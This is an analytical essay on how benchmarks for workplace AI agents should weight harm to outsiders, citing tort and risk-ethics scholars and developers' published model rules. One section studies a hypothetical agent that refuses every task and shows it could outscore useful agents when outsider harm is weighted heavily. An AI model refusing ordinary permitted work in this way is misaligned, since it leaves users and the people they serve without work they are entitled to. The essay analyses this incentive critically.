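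There seems to be little published work on what the harm weight should be in a test of AI agents. The closest may be by Riedl and Desai, who point out that if people could use an agent to make deals and then reject any liability for the harm it caused, nobody would want to deal with agents. That is a good reason to count harm to outsiders, but it doesn't suggest how much weight to give it. The main arguments for extra weight come from older work on accidents and risk.

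### Risks that go only one way

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should receive compensation for harm from "nonreciprocal" risks, which are greater than the risks they impose in return and of a different kind. An aircraft endangers the people in the houses below, who don't endanger the pilot. Two aircraft flying near each other create roughly equal risks, so neither pilot should owe the other compensation unless one flies carelessly.

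Many of the risks from workplace agents are one-sided. A clinic's agent can send a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, but the patient holds no comparable files on the clinic. Two wholesalers whose agents send each other invoices expose each other to similar risks, as the two pilots do. Fletcher's argument therefore supports special treatment for patients and tenants more clearly than for a company's trading partners.

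The balance of risk can also change as a technology spreads. Fletcher thinks the defendant in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the reservoir case, would not have been liable in textile country, where many landowners had their own reservoirs. (The Fletcher in the case is not the scholar.) If most businesses come to use agents, the risks between them will become more equal, but the risks to patients and tenants will remain one-sided.

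However, Fletcher was writing about compensation. He accepted that society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and he did not think that victims should be able to stop the activity. His argument is better support for making the letting agency compensate its tenants than for making it buy a more expensive AI agent. A supporter of extra weight could reply that Fletcher treats compensation as a substitute for equal security, so if most victims of misdirected letters are never compensated, only preventing the mistake can protect them. This reasonably extends Fletcher's view, but he doesn't make the argument himself.

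Fletcher's theory also suggests that a test should count harm from mistakes nobody could have foreseen. He separates the victim's right to compensation from the question of whether it is fair to make the defendant pay. A defendant who could not have known about a risk may have an excuse, but the excuse doesn't cancel the victim's right. The same reasoning applies to a test, because it measures what happens to outsiders rather than who is to blame.

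### Risks that people did not agree to

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the idea that people have a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others, then looks for a rule about when that right is overridden.

Risk analysts usually treat a risk as acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total harm. Hansson objects that this ignores who benefits and who is harmed. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and receive little of the money. But requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it, or requiring everyone's actual consent, would go too far, since either rule would let anyone stop strangers from driving through their town.

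Hansson therefore proposes an intermediate rule, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only within a system of risk-taking that benefits that person and shares its advantages fairly. The system can be large. For example, someone who lives near one factory may use products from a second, while the second factory's neighbours use products from the first.

Suppose agent A saves the letting agency €5 per letter compared with using a clerk, and the agency passes on €0.10 to its tenants, who bear €3 of expected harm per letter. Unless the tenants gain a lot from other businesses' agents, the system doesn't benefit them and isn't equitable. If the agency passed on €4, the tenants would come out ahead on average, but a tenant whose letter was misdirected would still have lost far more than she gained.

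Hansson's argument is a strong reason to look at outsiders separately, but it is hard to reconcile with a harm weight of any size. In a weighted total, a large enough saving for the business can still outweigh any harm to a tenant, and doubling the weight only raises the saving required. Someone who agrees with Hansson would want to know whether each group of outsiders is treated fairly, which a single total can't show.

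### Harm that is invisible or unpaid

Outsiders often can't see or correct an agent's mistake, which is a good reason to expect the harm to be large. If a lender's agent marks a debt as unpaid and nobody notices for three years, the borrower may be refused several loans, while an employee might have corrected a similar internal error within a day. But those refusals should be counted in *E*, the size of the external harm. If the test also raised the weight *w* because the error was hard to see, it would count the delay twice.

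The same applies to compensation. A tenant who is never compensated is worse off than one who is, but the misdirected letter did the same damage in both cases. At a weight of 1, the test already counts all of that damage.

A more practical argument for a weight above 1 is that buyers won't rely entirely on the test. Suppose a buyer has an internalised share of 10% and averages its own expected costs with the test's total. If the test uses a weight of 1, the buyer's effective weight is halfway between 0.1 and 1, or 0.55. That is below 0.83, so the buyer still chooses agent A. A test weight of 1.9 would raise the effective weight to 1, and the buyer would choose B.

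An obvious objection to giving harm to outsiders extra weight is that the test would misstate the total harm. A regulator or insurer that read the total as an estimate of actual losses would overestimate them. The correct weight would also differ from buyer to buyer, since a hospital that patients often sue already pays for a larger share of the harm it causes than a small shop does. It would be more honest to publish an accurate figure and use liability law to make buyers care about it.

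### Do equal losses matter equally?

The simplest objection to giving outsiders' losses extra weight is that a €100 loss is equally bad whoever suffers it. This is the utilitarian view, in which everyone's interests count equally and the best choice produces the greatest total benefit. According to *Justice and Reasonable Care in Negligence Law*, scholars generally assume that courts use a test of this kind to decide whether someone was careless, comparing the total risk with the total benefit. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traces his own approach to Immanuel Kant's philosophy, which places more emphasis on individual rights, and traces the rival approach to utilitarianism.

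Weighing harm to outsiders more heavily can give strange results because outsiders aren't always the weaker party. If a self-employed plumber's agent overpays a multinational supplier by €100, the plumber bears the loss. If it underpays by €100, the supplier bears the loss until somebody corrects the error. A weight of 2 on harm to outsiders would make the second mistake count as twice as bad as the first, although the plumber needs the money much more.

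A test's designers write each task, so they know who the victim is. They could give extra weight to losses suffered by people with little money, instead of using outsiders as a rough substitute for them. A supporter of extra weight for outsiders could answer that the rule works on average, because most outsiders are customers, patients and tenants, but the designers don't need to rely on an average when they know who each victim is.

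Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's view for a different reason. He argues that how far each side could have avoided a risk, and who benefits from the risky activity, matter more than whether the risk is reciprocal. For a misdirected letter, these factors usually lead to the same answer as Fletcher's view, because the tenant couldn't have prevented the mistake and the agency gets most of the benefit. The answers can differ if a customer types the wrong address into a form and gets a discount for using the agent. Like Fletcher, though, Slavny addresses who should pay compensation, not how to grade an agent.

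Loyalty is another argument against giving harm to outsiders extra weight. Human agents have a legal duty to put their employer's or client's interests ahead of their own. Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be similarly loyal to the user, except where that would break the law. An agent that gave up €3.50 of its user's money to save a stranger €2.40 would not be very loyal. But loyalty doesn't excuse carelessness towards other people. A loyal clerk still has to check the address on an envelope, and a test can grade how well an agent makes such checks without requiring it to represent the recipient's interests.

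### Has the severity grade already included it?

Many tests grade harm on a scale instead of estimating it in euros, and the grades may already reflect the reasons for giving harm to outsiders extra weight. Suppose a judge would give a leaked salary 20 points out of 100 if the person affected could do something about it, but gives it 60 because they can't. If the test then multiplies harm to outsiders by 3 for the same reason, the leak counts as 180 points, which is nine times the 20 points, though the designers may think they have only tripled it.

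This problem is fairly easy to solve. The instructions could tell judges to grade only the size of the loss, and the weight could account for consent, reversibility and similar factors. Or judges could consider everything, and the test could keep the weight at 1. The second option is probably better because those factors vary so much between outsiders. For example, a customer who ticked a box allowing an agent to handle her complaint has consented to more than a stranger whom the agent mentions in an email.

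### Employees did not choose the agent either

An agent might reveal an employee's poor performance in the company calendar. That employee had no more say in choosing the agent than a customer did. A test that classifies her humiliation as internal harm counts her loss as the company's own.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) describes a method for sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for combinations of roles that seem unfair. The table applies these roles to the broker case.

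| Party | Exposed to mistakes? | Benefits from the agent? | Decides whether to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Employee who sends the mailings | Yes, through blame and extra work | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Client | Yes | Sometimes, through lower fees | No |
| Stranger falsely described in a letter | Yes | Not directly | No |

The employee's row is more like the client's than the broker's. Hansson also has employees in mind when he requires a system of risk-taking to be equitable. He imagines a society in which one class lives safely while another does dangerous work and receives barely more than it would have outside society. This arrangement benefits both classes but is unfair.

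In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so minimising deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to impose that risk on one individual. Giving more weight to harm to outsiders, here the neighbours, would strengthen the case for sending the employee in.

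Radiation safety rules protect outsiders more strictly than workers. EU law generally limits a radiation worker's dose to 20 millisieverts a year and a member of the public's to 1. One justification is that workers know about the risk, receive training and get paid. But the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* recommends more caution about letting workers receive higher doses than the public. An office worker whose employer installs an agent may have received neither training nor extra pay.

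A supporter of extra weight could accept all this and apply the extra weight to harm to employees too. The formula would then have to separate the company's losses from its employees' losses. That is a sensible change, but it means that the important distinction is whether someone chose the agent, not whether they are outside the business.

### Would agents do better by refusing to work?

If a test weighs harm to outsiders very heavily, an agent that does nothing could score higher than one that does useful work, because an idle agent will never send a letter to the wrong person.

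Suppose agent C refuses every task, so an employee has to write each letter at a cost of €10. If the refusals don't harm outsiders, C's total is €10 at any weight. But refusals often affect outsiders. A tenant may get her deposit late because the employee is busy, or a patient may miss an appointment because no reminder arrived. The last column includes an assumed average harm to outsiders of €1 per task.

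| Harm weight | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C, if refusals don't harm outsiders | Agent C, if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €4.30 | €6.06 | €10.00 | €10.10 |
| 1 | €7.00 | €6.60 | €10.00 | €11.00 |
| 3 | €13.00 | €7.80 | €10.00 | €13.00 |
| 10 | €34.00 | €12.00 | €10.00 | €20.00 |

If refusals don't harm outsiders, C beats B at any weight above about 6.7. If they do, B beats C at every weight, because B causes less harm to both outsiders and the business. C still beats A at weights above 3, but that ranking may be correct, since A causes outsiders three times as much harm as doing nothing.

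The objection is therefore strongest against tests that count only harmful actions. A test that also counts letters that never arrive can use a high weight without rewarding useless agents. That harm is difficult to measure, though, because the designers have to imagine what a tenant would have done with a letter she didn't get, whereas a misdirected letter leaves a record. If they overlook those losses, a moderate weight is safer than a high one.

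### What developers tell their models about outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Neither set of rules assigns a weight to harm, but both give some idea of how the companies want their models to treat people other than the user.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow, from people, including third parties, whose interests Claude should consider even though they give it no instructions. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

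Under Claude's constitution, Claude should usually side with the business that deploys it when the business and the user want different things. One exception is when doing so would mean "causing significant harm to third parties". The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect others. A safety code sets a limit that a client's savings can't outweigh, so a builder can't leave out a fire escape however much money that would save.

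For most decisions, however, Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh harms against benefits. How much a harm should count depends on factors including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. People cite several of these as reasons to give harm to outsiders extra weight, but being an outsider is not itself on the list. A benchmark that followed this list would give more weight to a misdirected diagnosis than to a misdirected invoice, even if both went to outsiders.

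The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions that nobody asked for. It compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted with one who does so on the client's instructions. Honest mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file, are usually actions that nobody asked for. But a rule about good judgment can prevent only some of them, because an agent that cares about tenants' privacy can still pick the wrong Ms Novak.

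The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, deals with mistakes more directly (OpenAI, 2025). It recommends reducing the impact of errors by controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

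Controlling side effects protects outsiders as well as the business, but informing the user protects outsiders only if the user acts on the information. If an agent warns a clerk that it isn't sure which of two Ms Novaks to write to, the clerk can check, but the two women can't. The Model Spec also tells models to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. Those exceptions are designed for harmful requests, and "send Ms Novak her deposit receipt" isn't a harmful request.

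### One score, two scores or a limit

A benchmark could publish a single weighted total, as in the examples above. The total is easy to read and makes agents easy to rank, but somebody has to choose the weight, and a reader who disagrees with that choice can't recalculate the result. A reader also can't tell from agent A's total of €7.00 that €3 of it fell on outsiders.

A high weight also makes the total less reliable, because serious mistakes that harm outsiders are rare. In a test of 3,000 letters, agent A would misdirect three on average and agent B fewer than one. In about 15% of such tests, B would misdirect at least as many as A. Each misdirected letter adds €1 to the average harm per task at a weight of 1 and €5 at a weight of 5, so at the higher weight a single chance mistake could outweigh the €2 difference in staff time.

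Publishing separate scores for internal and external harm avoids having to choose a weight and keeps information that a combined score would lose. A would score €4 for internal harm and €3 for external harm, and B would score €6 and €0.60. Readers could apply their own weight to external harm, or calculate that B is better at any weight above 0.83. A third agent that scored €7 and €3.50 would be worse than A on both scores, and therefore at any weight. Another score could cover harm to employees.

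The weakness of two scores is that they leave the choice to the buyer. A letting agency with an internalised share of 10% would buy A because it saves the agency money. But its tenants' lawyers could later ask why it chose an agent that was five times as harmful to outsiders, according to the published figures. An insurer could also use the external score to set premiums, which it couldn't do with a total that included the agency's staff costs.

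The third design sets a maximum rate of external harm and ranks only the agents that stay below it. With a limit of €1 per task, A fails and B passes, however much staff time A saves. This is closer to Hansson's view than a weighted total is, because savings for the business can't make up for harm to tenants above the limit. It also resembles the constitution's "hard constraints", which rule out certain actions instead of weighing them against other considerations.

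The limit is hard to choose. An agent with €4.50 of internal harm and €1.10 of external harm would fail, although its total at a weight of 1 is €5.60, which is €1 less than B's. A limit also creates no incentive to improve an agent that already passes. Hansson himself doubts that a theory of rights can justify a threshold for acceptable risk. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a tradition that says stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no principled way to choose a threshold.

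Askell and colleagues accept that absolute rules will sometimes give the wrong answer, and they reserve them for extreme harms such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. A misdirected rent statement is far less serious. Limits make more sense for serious, irreversible mistakes, such as sending medical records to strangers, than for all harm to outsiders. Even for those mistakes, a vendor would need tens of thousands of error-free runs to prove a very low error rate.

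For most office work, it seems best to score harm to outsiders and harm to the business separately, perhaps adding a total that weights them equally for readers who want a single ranking. The arguments for giving harm to outsiders extra weight are mostly reasons to compensate outsiders, to estimate their losses properly or to refuse to trade those losses against the business's savings, and a higher weight does none of these well.

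The external score would be more useful if it also gave the risk to each person. Suppose a tenant's details appear in one letter a month. The chance that at least one of those letters goes to a stranger within a year is about 1.2% with agent A and 0.24% with agent B. A tenant could understand those figures and compare them with the rent reduction, if any, that she gets because the agency uses an agent.
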